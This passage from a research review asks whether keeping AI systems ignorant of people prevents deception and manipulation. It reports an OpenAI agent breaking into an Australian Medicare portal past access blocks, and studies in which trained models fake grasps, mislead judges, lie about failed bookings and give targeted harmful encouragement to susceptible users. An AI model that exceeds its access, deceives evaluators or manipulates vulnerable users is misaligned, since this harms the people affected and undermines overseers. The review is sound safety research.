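Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Without an account or password, it got the server to run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small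 test file. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, adds that the agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information, deleted data or kept a way to get back in. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still called the incident "obviously unacceptable", as Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*.

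A lack of knowledge about people probably doesn't explain this. Language models learn from human writing, and this one could very probably have explained why a health agency keeps part of its website closed. But having that knowledge did not guarantee that the model would act on it, just as the language models that worked out what people believed still chose the wrong plan.

The case also does not support building systems without models of people. The agent exploited a weakness in a server without needing to deceive anyone. A system with the same programming skills but no understanding of people could have found the same weakness, and would have had even less reason to treat an access block as more than a technical obstacle.

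The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models, so the breach doesn't show what would have happened under the kind of supervision Shah has in mind. Even so, it is an example of how slowly a company can discover what its own agents have done. According to Information Age, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September. The agency noticed the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

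In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for both the unauthorised access and its response. Other cases also involved delays. In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported further incidents involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them.

Reviewing an agent's work months later cannot prevent a breach. Overseers would have to catch the agent as it breaks in, or developers would have to remove its reason for doing so. A path-specific objective might remove that reason by scoring the agent's research as though the closed files had stayed closed, just as it scored the short way to the ice-cream as though the person had not moved. The agent would then gain nothing from getting past the barrier. But the agent visits websites that its developers have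 never seen, so they cannot mark every barrier in advance. The agent would need some understanding of people to tell a deliberate barrier from a technical fault.

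## Does withholding human models prevent manipulation and deception?

A system can come to mislead people through planning or selection. A system that plans uses a model of a person to predict what they would believe after each possible action, then picks an action that gives them a false belief that serves its goal. Selection doesn't require a model of people. The system tries many things, people reward whatever looks good, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more common, including behaviour that only looked good.

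Withholding human models makes it harder for an AI system to plan manipulation or deception. It does much less to stop training from selecting for manipulative or deceptive behavior, because the people who give the rewards supply the information about what fools them.

### The robot hand

In an early example of selection, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs without giving them a score to maximise (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one in each pair that came closer to the goal. A second model learned to predict these choices, and the robot trained on its predictions. People had to judge less than 1% of what the robot did. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, one simulated robot learned to do a backflip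 from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour.

Another robot, which was supposed to grasp objects, learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp on video. Training reinforced this because it earned approval. Nothing in the task required the robot to know what a camera or a viewer was.

Suppose 10,000 random attempts include 10 real grasps and 100 that only look real on video. An evaluator who cannot tell them apart rewards all 110, 91% of which are fakes. If a second camera exposes 95 of the fakes, the evaluator rewards 15 attempts, a third of which are fakes. OpenAI solved the actual problem in a similar way, by adding thick white lines to the picture so that evaluators could judge depth, without changing what the robot knew.

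The set-up did include a simple model of the evaluators, which predicted their choices. But a person scoring every attempt by hand would have rewarded the same fake grasps. The predictor reduced the number of attempts people had to score, and it passed on a mistake that the evaluators had made themselves.

Whether the robot deceived its evaluator depends on the definition of deception. The survey *AI Deception* lists three abilities a system needs to deceive: perceiving the world and itself, planning strategically, and carrying out the plan. The robot showed no sign of strategic planning. The survey's definition also requires the evaluator's belief to differ from the robot's, and the robot had no obvious belief about the object. You could call the episode an evaluation error instead, but the evaluator still approved a failed grasp.

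### How knowledge of people changes the odds

Knowing about people can still make selection worse. In the formula from OpenAI's 2019 work on fine-tuning, training scales an output's original probability, ρ, by a factor that depends on its reward. If evaluators cannot tell a fake from a real success, both earn the same reward and the factor is the same, so

π(fake) / π(real) = ρ(fake) / ρ(real)

where π is the probability after training. Both become more common, but the balance between them stays as it was.

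A model of people affects that balance through ρ, because a system that can predict what looks convincing may produce convincing fakes more often to begin with. Approval is then weaker evidence of quality, as in Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about independent audits. Withholding human models therefore reduces the problem, but removes it only if the system never produces a convincing fake by chance.

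The two routes also differ in how much practice they need. Selection requires repeated attempts with feedback, whereas a planner could mislead someone on its first attempt, in a situation where it has never been rewarded. Withholding human models should therefore protect best against a single unprecedented deception, such as hiding a break-in from overseers, and least against a trick that is rewarded thousands of times during training.

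### Language models trained on approval

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a descendant of the 2017 method. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem.

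The researchers trained models with about seven billion parameters, small by today's standards. They hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes per answer and ten per program, and did not know whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF. Each comparison used 250 questions. Approval rose in every case, but correctness barely improved.

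| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

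After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so the judges relied on their own tests, which many wrong programs also passed.

The programming result is the most informative about selection because no person gave feedback during that training. The researchers had noticed in a pilot study that people check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This automated reward had the same weakness as the human judges, and it was enough to produce programs that fooled them. The tricks also worked on tests the model had never encountered, so selection can teach more than how to pass one particular check.

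The question-answering results are weaker evidence than they appear. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models scored the arguments without seeing the passage. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

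Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two question-answering set-ups with the full passages, a newer model and revised prompts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the original pattern, in which the model earned more reward while becoming less accurate, disappeared. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the original pattern did not return. They did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model, but they noted that the programming set-up also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators often cannot check everything.

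The disagreement is mostly about how realistic the training was. Both sets of results are consistent with misleading answers becoming more common when the model, the evaluator or both cannot determine the truth. In the repeated experiment, the model could still use everything it had learned about people from human text, but answering correctly had become a better way to earn reward.

Other studies also give mixed results. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared models before and after this kind of training. Deception fell by as much as 70% in a cooperative conversation about nutrition and 24% in one about charity. In negotiations and a conversation about housing, where misleading the other party could help the model with its task, the trained models often deceived more. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF made a small Llama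 model more likely to make unjustifiably positive claims. The increase was larger when the model had no information about the truth than when it had negative information.

Sycophancy can also arise from selection. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data, which found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes conditions under which preference data can tilt the reward towards such answers and so change the model's behaviour. The resulting habit need not involve much psychology, because a system can agree with an opinion the user has just typed without a model of why people like agreement.

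### What facts about one person add

If knowing about people makes a system more persuasive, telling it about the person it is talking to might make it even more so. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 900 participants, who each debated a social or political question for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

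The researchers compared the odds that a participant agreed more with the opponent after the debate, using debates between two people without personal information as the baseline.

- GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds by 81.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 26.0% to 160.7%.
- GPT-4 without it raised them by 21.9%, but the interval ran from −16.2% to 77.3%, so there may have been no effect.
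- Human opponents with personal information lowered them by 15.7%, which was also compatible with no effect.

These figures show that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than a human opponent. To isolate the effect of the information, you have to compare GPT-4 with and without it. The paper originally reported a statistically significant difference between the two (p = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (2026), published in September, fixed a calculation error. After the correction, the estimated advantage is 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% and a p-value of 0.07, so the information may have helped a great deal or not at all.

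A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), was able to measure small effects. In it, 76,977 UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a percentage scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

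The researchers personalised the models in three ways. They put the participant's initial opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations that included personal data, or used personal data to choose between possible replies. The effect was similar each time and never exceeded one percentage point.

| Change to the model or its instructions | Added shift in opinion |
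|---|---|
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 points |
| Instructions to give facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 points |
| Choosing replies with a model that predicts persuasion, for open models | 2.32 points |
| The same method, for models that companies had already trained extensively | 0.63 points |

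With only the basic instruction, the models shifted opinion by 8.34 points, so personal information added about a twentieth to that.

At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model selected the one it expected to change the participant's mind most. The second model was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, so it was a model of people built for this purpose. For open models, this general knowledge of what persuades people increased persuasion about five times as much as facts about the individual did, but the two effects were much closer for the companies' models.

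The most successful instruction was to provide information. Strategies that produced more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and each additional claim went with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Some instructions based on theories of persuasion, including moral reframing (presenting an argument in terms of the listener's own values), did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

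A system that knew its subject but nothing about people might still be persuasive. It could support a bad bridge design with pages of calculations, some of them wrong, and an engineer with only an afternoon to review them might be impressed by the quantity. But without a model of the engineer, the system could not work out which errors the engineer was most likely to miss.

### Targeting the susceptible

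Average effects can conceal serious harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from users instead of paid evaluators, with another language model playing the users. In each round, the researchers kept the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as examples to follow and the bottom sixteenth as examples to avoid. New behaviour arose only through random variation in the trained model's replies.

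The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training and behaved well in most of the tests. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to say that bookings had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. It also encouraged users to do harmful things they wanted to do. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit considered selling medication from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to avoid being noticed.

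The researchers then made only some of the simulated users respond well to harmful encouragement, and described those users as gullible or dependent in a profile that the model could read. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice.

Invented numbers show why the profile matters. Suppose harmful encouragement gains 3 points of feedback from a susceptible user and loses 1 point with anyone else. If 2% of users are susceptible and the model cannot tell who they are, encouraging everyone changes the average rating by

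0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.92

so training discourages it. It would pay only if more than a quarter of users were susceptible. If a profile identifies the susceptible users, the model gains 3 points from each of them and loses nothing elsewhere, however rare they are. Withholding facts about individuals can therefore remove the reward for targeting them.

This protection is fragile, because a model can use a detail unrelated to how people think to learn which users to target with harmful encouragement. In one version of the experiment, half the users were susceptible, and the profiles differed only in favourite colour. Susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles described people as gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more cautious.

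Removing the profiles did not solve the problem either. When both kinds of user began with identical profiles and messages, the model could distinguish them only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users. In another version, with no profile and only faint clues in the opening message, the model had difficulty telling the users apart after one exchange but not after two.

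Williams and colleagues think paid evaluators are harder to target than users because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it. It can learn tricks that work on evaluators in general, but not ones that exploit an individual's weaknesses. Developers can keep that advantage without building a system that lacks models of people, as long as evaluators don't reveal things about themselves by chatting with the model. The same reasoning suggests that remembering users between conversations adds risk, and the researchers warn that it could let a model learn harmful behaviour that appears with only one person.

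It is hard to say how often this would happen in practice, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour and some scenarios were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always failed. But in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, which, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, had become so flattering that it was unreliable. Chandna and colleagues, who are sceptical of the evidence about paid evaluators, accept that optimising for user feedback has led production systems to mislead people.

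These experiments withhold facts about one user from AI models that have learned a great deal about people in general from human writing, so none of them tests a system built without models of people. Even the model given only a user's favourite colour could encourage a gambler. The small effect of personalisation in Hackenburg's study therefore does not show that human models contribute little to persuasion, because general knowledge about people may already provide most of the benefit.

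### Penalising manipulation

A developer who can't prevent manipulation might try to detect and penalise it, but that also requires knowledge of people. Williams and colleagues used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This model detected blatant cases, such as encouraging drug use, better than subtle ones. Once the filter stopped the booking assistant from learning to lie about failed bookings, the assistant learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

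That polite question about the weather would be harmless from a friend. To recognise it as manipulation, a judge has to understand that the user wants a ticket, does not know the tool has failed, and may give up for a reason unrelated to the failure. A judge without a model of beliefs would miss the manipulation.

Recommendation systems raise the same problem over longer periods. Williams and colleagues cite a 2022 proposal by Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell to estimate how a recommendation system shifts people's preferences, and penalise the shifts. In simplified form, such a penalty could give the system a score of

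R − λ × D(P₁, P₀)

where R is its usual reward, P₁ is what the user comes to prefer under its recommendations, and P₀ is what they would have preferred under some acceptable default. D measures the difference between the two, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose crime stories make up 20% of what a reader likes, and a year later they make up 50%. If the figure would have reached 30% anyway, the recommendations caused a shift of 20 points, not 30. To calculate this, the developer has to estimate how the reader's tastes would have changed without the recommendations. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective needs a similar estimate, although it withholds the reward for changing someone's preferences instead of penalizing the change.

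The developer must also decide which changes in people's tastes are bad. Tastes change when people learn something, so a penalty on every change would discourage a system from teaching them anything. Williams and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by Carroll and others, warn that such methods may not prevent harm without unrealistic assumptions.

A model that can estimate how a reply will shift someone's beliefs can also be used to shift them. Hackenburg's team used such predictions to choose the most persuasive reply. A developer could use the same predictions to choose the reply that would shift someone's beliefs least, but reversing that instruction would make the system choose the most persuasive reply again.

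One compromise is to give a model of people to a separate overseer but not to the system doing the work. The overseer could recognise a misleading design or message, and the worker could not use the overseer's model to plan one. But if the overseer's verdicts are used to train the worker, the training also rewards whatever the overseer misses. The booking assistant found such a gap. An overseer that only blocks bad outputs, and never trains the worker, would create less pressure to find these gaps but would leave the worker's bad habits in place.

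### An experiment that would settle the question

To find out how much a human model contributes, researchers could train two AI systems of the same size on the same amount of data, mostly mathematics, physics, computer code and simulations. The only difference would be that one system's data included some material about people, where the other's had more technical material.

Both models would then train on the same kind of feedback, from the same group of evaluators, on tasks such as controlling a robot hand or designing a bridge. The evaluators would have limited time and an imperfect view. The researchers would need an independent way to check which outputs were really good, such as a detailed physical simulation that neither model trained on.

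The comparison would be fair only if the models were about equally good at the task before the feedback began. The researchers would also need to confirm that the blind model really was blind, for instance by testing whether it could predict evaluators' choices from anything other than the quality of the work. Adding a third model, with general knowledge of people plus a profile of each evaluator, would connect the results to existing research on personalisation.

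The main measure would be how often evaluators accept bad outputs, before and after training. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 48% and 38%, the study would need about 380 independent judgements of bad outputs from each model. A study like Wen's could collect that many, though training the models from scratch would cost far more than adjusting existing ones.

A further test could distinguish planning from selection. After training, the researchers would tell both models that the evaluators now had a second camera in a new position, and give them no more feedback. A trick learned purely by selection should fail if it works only from the old angle, whereas a model that plans around what the evaluators can see could adjust at once.

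If evaluators came to accept bad outputs equally often from both models, and neither model adjusted to the new camera, withholding human models would offer little protection in this setting, and better evaluation would help more. If evaluators came to accept bad outputs only from the model with knowledge of people, Kumar and Garrabrant's case would be much stronger. Both models might also learn to exploit the first camera, while only the model with knowledge of people could get around the second. Withholding human models would then protect people from new deceptions, but not from those the models had learned from human feedback.

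## Can a capable system be kept ignorant of people?

Developers can keep a chess program ignorant of people because nothing on the board depends on them. This is much harder with a system that reads human writing, or one that works among people toward goals that depend on what they do. Researchers have had some success in keeping specialist knowledge out of language models, but knowledge of people is spread far more widely than a specialty such as medicine. Researchers also have no reliable way to confirm that a system lacks knowledge of people.

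### Testing for ignorance

A system that knows about people may still answer a developer's questions about them wrongly, either because of the questions' format or because it doesn't use what it knows. Wrong answers are therefore an unreliable sign of ignorance. A better test would look for information about people inside the system, whatever the system does with it.

Mutual information is a way to say how much is there. Suppose half of all bridge inspectors distrust arches, and you have to guess whether a particular inspector does. You are uncertain by one bit. If you then examine a system that trained on this inspector's verdicts, and what you find lets you guess correctly 90% of the time, your uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.53 bits. In symbols,

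I(X; M) = H(X) − H(X | M)

where X is the fact about people, M is the system, H(X) is your uncertainty about X beforehand, and H(X | M) is your average uncertainty after examining the system.

Garrabrant used this measure only as a rough guide. A listener at his conversation with Shah objected that it is too broad, because almost any system would have some mutual information with people. For example, a system that has information about the strength of gravity also has some information about how people fall. The listener suggested counting only the information about people that goes beyond physics and other background facts.

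Garrabrant tentatively called a better concept "logical mutual information", which nobody has yet defined. One gap in the ordinary definition of mutual information is that it treats everything that follows from known facts as already known. The trillionth digit of pi has no entropy under that definition, though you probably don't know what the digit is. Similarly, a system might hold facts that imply a good deal about people but be unable to work out the implications until it has more computing power.

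Mutual information also requires a fact that could have been different. Developers could train 100 copies of a system with 100 different inspectors, then check whether anyone can tell from a copy which inspector trained it. They cannot do the same for facts that hold for everyone. All 100 copies train in a world where people slip on wet floors, so comparing them would not reveal whether they know this. A commenter on a June 2021 post by Christiano pointed out that nobody can repeat the training in worlds where humans are different.

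The same commenter described a test in the form of a game. A second AI model, the adversary, examines the system's intermediate calculations and tries to extract facts about people. Developers train the system until the adversary fails. The test works only if the adversary doesn't already know those facts, because otherwise it could answer correctly without getting them from the system.

However, developers have to train the adversary to answer questions about people, and it may learn the facts from that training rather than from the system. They could prevent this by giving the adversary little training time or computing power. But the system might then store a great deal of knowledge about people in a form that such a weak adversary can't read.

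Developers could compare the adversary with a second one that has the same training but no access to the system's internals. If the first adversary does better, the difference should come from information in the system. The comparison would still miss well-hidden information. It could also overstate what the system has learned, since the filtered models that Rathi and Radford trained could recognise medical text despite having learned very little medicine.

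A more practical test measures how much extra training, in examples or computing power, a system needs before it shows the missing knowledge. If a few examples are enough, the system probably had the knowledge already. *Deep Ignorance* cites several earlier papers which argue that resistance to this kind of retraining is strong evidence that a model really lacks an ability. The test can show that one system is further from understanding people than another, but not that either has no understanding of them.

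### Hiding people to encourage honesty

Christiano's post considered hiding information about people from a system to make it answer questions honestly. Suppose a system monitors a bridge, and inspectors train it by asking which parts are sound and grading its answers. It could learn to report what it has worked out about the steel, or it could learn to predict what an inspector would conclude and report that instead.

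Both policies get perfect scores as long as the inspector is right. They give different answers when a crack forms under the paint, because the inspector would miss it and call the part sound. Christiano worried that predicting the inspector's answer might be easier to learn, especially for a system that can reuse an existing model of people.

If the system knew nothing about people, it would have no model of them to reuse, and training might favour the honest policy. Developers could also hide some details of the training process to make it harder for the system to work out how people were marking its answers.

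Christiano decided this probably wasn't a good solution. He thought information about people would inevitably leak, partly because the things people make show how they reason and which concepts they find natural. The monitoring system would have the bridge's drawings, and the position of the inspection hatches would show which joints an inspector can see. Training might then produce something between honest reporting and prediction. A moderate leak might be harmless, but he was uncomfortable relying on that.

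Even if developers hide information, the system could also learn to translate its own picture of the bridge into the inspectors' picture and answer from theirs. The marked answers contain enough information for this, and developers can't hide them from a system that has to learn from them.

Christiano objected more generally to "security through obscurity", which means relying on an opponent not to find out how something works. Cryptographers prefer to assume that the opponent knows the method and lacks only a key, because they can make a key harder to guess. A fixed set of facts about people gets no harder to discover as AI improves. Christiano had more hope for training processes that included other AI systems, because their complexity could grow along with the abilities of the system in training.

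He didn't entirely rule out hiding information. It would defeat his particular arguments that the problem was hard, and he could imagine returning to it if other approaches failed. His objections are also weaker if a program does the scoring, as it can when the question is whether a beam will carry a given load. The system then has no human scores to learn from, although the drawings could still leak information.

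### What a competent agent has to learn

Christiano was concerned with what a system might pick up about people. A system may also have to learn about them to do its job. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent which can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They assume that:

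- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in;
- the agent can get from any state to any other, and the chance that an action has a given result does not change over time;
- each goal consists of up to n subgoals in order, or a choice between several such sequences;
- the agent's chance of achieving any of these goals is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

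The model is a set of probabilities. For each action, it gives the probability P that the environment moves from one state to another. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can calculate an estimate P̂, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, so that the agent is always at least 90% as likely to succeed as the best possible agent. The estimate is within 0.24 of the true probability if the agent can handle 11 subgoals, and within 0.07 if it can handle 101. An agent with only a tenth of the best agent's chance of success would also give an estimate within 0.07 if it could handle 1,001 subgoals.

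The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two outcomes. For example, a robot pushing a door that sometimes sticks could aim for the door to open at most k times in its next 10 attempts, or more than k times. If the robot starts to prefer the first goal when k reaches 7, it is acting as though the door opens about 70% of the time. An observer can infer this probability from the robot's choices even if no part of its program records it.

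The bound is much looser for rare events. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, an agent that handles 101 subgoals could misestimate that chance by 1.5 percentage points, so it might treat the event as impossible. This is a problem for supporters of blind systems, because a competent agent may have to learn what people usually do but can still know nothing about a rare accident that would injure them.

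Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. To choose well, it has to compare its chance of completing the repair with its chance of finding an engineer. If engineers spend their mornings in one workshop and their afternoons in another, a robot that chooses well has to learn their routine in some form.

The theorem does not require the robot to know what engineers think. If its goal is only to raise the alarm, it can succeed with a model of where engineers go. But if the goal is to get the machine working, the outcome may depend on whether the engineer believes the alarm, and a robot that ignores this will sometimes choose badly. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that what a model represents can depend on which information is useful for prediction and decisions.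 This supports Shah's view that a system's task largely determines how much it models people.

An agent that works only on bridge loads in a simulator can satisfy every assumption of the theorem without learning anything about people, because its environment contains none. The theorem does not cover myopic agents, whose goals must be met immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one, reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities. Hubinger's hope that a STEM AI could be myopic is therefore consistent with this result, although such an agent could not plan a project with many steps.

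The original proof covers only environments that the agent can see completely, and no real workshop meets that condition. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to environments that the agent can see only partly. Neither version shows that an agent uses its model to plan.

The method of proof could also help test whether a system is ignorant of people. An overseer could give a robot pairs of goals whose chances of success depend on people, and see whether its choices track those chances. In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. But the test can miss knowledge, because a system that plans badly, for example, may know more than its choices reveal.

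### Training only on the task

If a task doesn't involve people, a developer can try to train a system on that task alone. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found in *On the creation of narrow AI* that this can fail because some skills are very hard to learn without simpler ones to build on.

Researchers gave small neural networks strings of ones and zeros. The network had to determine whether the number of ones in certain positions was odd or even. Four simple tasks used four different positions each, and a composite task used all 16. Extra digits at the start of the string indicated which task to do.

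When training included the simple tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within two billion examples, typically in fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within two billion. The networks with the broader training probably first computed whether each group of four digits was odd or even, then combined the four results, while the others had to find a pattern in 16 digits at once.

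Something similar might happen with engineering. For example, if a network learned to plan from stories about people and then used that skill to design bridges, training on bridges alone might produce a much weaker designer. But the experiment doesn't show that any engineering skill depends on human text. The simpler tasks in the experiment were also about strings of digits, so a developer might be able to teach planning with puzzles instead of stories.

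Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show equally strong effects. They point out that developers can train many specialised systems on data from one field, and that self-driving cars, unlike language models, do not need to learn from a broad collection of text.

Another option is to train a general system and then remove what it doesn't need. Researchers taught networks two separate composite skills. To keep only one, they deleted the neurons that mattered least to it, removing as many as they could without losing that skill. A little more training often recovered some of the other skill. The result varied from network to network because the two skills shared neurons in only some of them.

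A different method worked better. Before deleting any neurons, the researchers trained the network further on the skill they wanted, with a penalty that pushed the connections of unneeded neurons towards zero. Afterwards they could not recover the unwanted skill, no matter how few neurons they deleted. This is encouraging, but they showed it only on the artificial task.

They also tried to turn a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, into a specialist in Python programming. After some further training, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. The model did not appear to have separate Python and non-Python neurons. The neurons used to model people might be just as hard to find, particularly if other models resemble the one Sahin and colleagues studied, which used the same mechanism for beliefs and for outdated photographs.

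Michaud and colleagues found that cutting down a general language model was much more efficient than training a specialized Python model from scratch. So the most efficient way to build a narrow system may be to start with one that already contains a lot of information about people. They did not test what information about other subjects remained in their smaller language models.

The experiments leave open whether a narrow system can be as capable as a general one. If a general model's ability comes from many separate skills, developers should in principle be able to transfer only the ones they want. If it comes from a single general method of thinking, they may not be able to separate engineering skill from everything else.

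### Filtering the training data

Developers can also remove a subject from the data before they train a model. *Deep Ignorance* did this with text related to biological threats, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. The resulting models did no better than chance on one test of the removed knowledge, and the paper reports no decline in unrelated abilities.

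The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models that had learned the material and then had it suppressed.

Rathi and Radford filtered medical text from training data by removing individual words and passages instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. The model trained with individual passages removed scored close to chance on medical exam questions, and one filtered model's output described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

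In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by interrupting ordinary training on filtered data with steps that made the model worse at medical text. Their one-billion-parameter model then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

These results show that developers can make a model ignorant of a subject and make that ignorance hard to reverse. But medicine and virology have their own vocabulary, which makes text about them fairly easy to find. Knowledge of people is harder to isolate because it also appears in text about other subjects. A recipe shows what its author expects the reader to know, and a repair manual shows which mistakes its author expects people to make.

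A model can also learn a lot from the little text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford describe how GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. They also cite evidence that some text improves a model's knowledge of a subject without being about that subject. A filter that removed everything informative about people would probably have to remove almost all human writing, leaving the model almost nothing to learn language from.

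Even a narrower filter can weaken a model in related subjects. Removing medical passages made Rathi and Radford's models slightly worse at biology, though not at other sciences. The subjects related to psychology include economics, history, product design and much of law. Developers also have a commercial reason not to filter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, with enough computing power, models do best with no filter at all, because large models can learn even from poor text. The paper studied the removal of low-quality data, not particular subjects, but it suggests that discarding text may reduce a model's general ability.

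A filtered model can also use knowledge that someone gives it later. *Deep Ignorance* tested models on 1,000 questions about biological threats, each preceded by a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model. A further safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful material, made the models worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and access to the abstracts.

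This is a serious weakness for a system that talks to people, because every message contains information about the person who wrote it. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, models learned to recognise susceptible users from their replies alone. A truly blind system might make less of such clues because it would lack comparable background knowledge, whereas the filtered biology models could still read English and understood a good deal of general biology. The blind system would still collect more clues with every conversation.

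*Deep Ignorance* describes a possible benefit of this weakness. A company that keeps control of its model could leave dangerous knowledge out of training and let only trusted users connect the model to a database that contains it. A developer could treat knowledge of people similarly and give a system only what it needs for a particular job, much like the approved models in Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie.

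Retraining can also undo a model's ignorance of people more easily than its ignorance of biological threats. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that 300 million tokens of retraining is not very much, and that anyone able to run a short attack could probably run a longer one. It expects the main obstacle to be finding good material, since the collection it used and the accompanying tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make. Someone who wanted to teach a model about people would not have this difficulty, because novels, court records and online arguments are easy to find.

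### Learning without human examples

Some systems have reached a very high level without any human examples to filter. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, learned by playing against itself, and beat the leading programs of the time. AlphaGeometry (2024) trained on about 100 million examples that a program had generated, and solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

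Both systems depended on a setting that people could describe exactly. The rules of chess determine what each move does and who has won, and a program can check every step of a geometric proof. Nobody has a comparable description of a hospital or a building site. People also did some of the work for these systems. For AlphaGeometry, they wrote the deduction rules and translated the olympiad problems into a formal language.

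In most other fields, general models have done better. Michaud and colleagues observed in 2025 that the best system in a given field was usually a general one, and that developers of specialised models usually started with a general model and trained it further. The best models at mathematics and programming also knew about Roman history and home cooking. This doesn't prove that the extra knowledge helps with mathematics, because companies have invested far more in general models than in systems that learn without human data.

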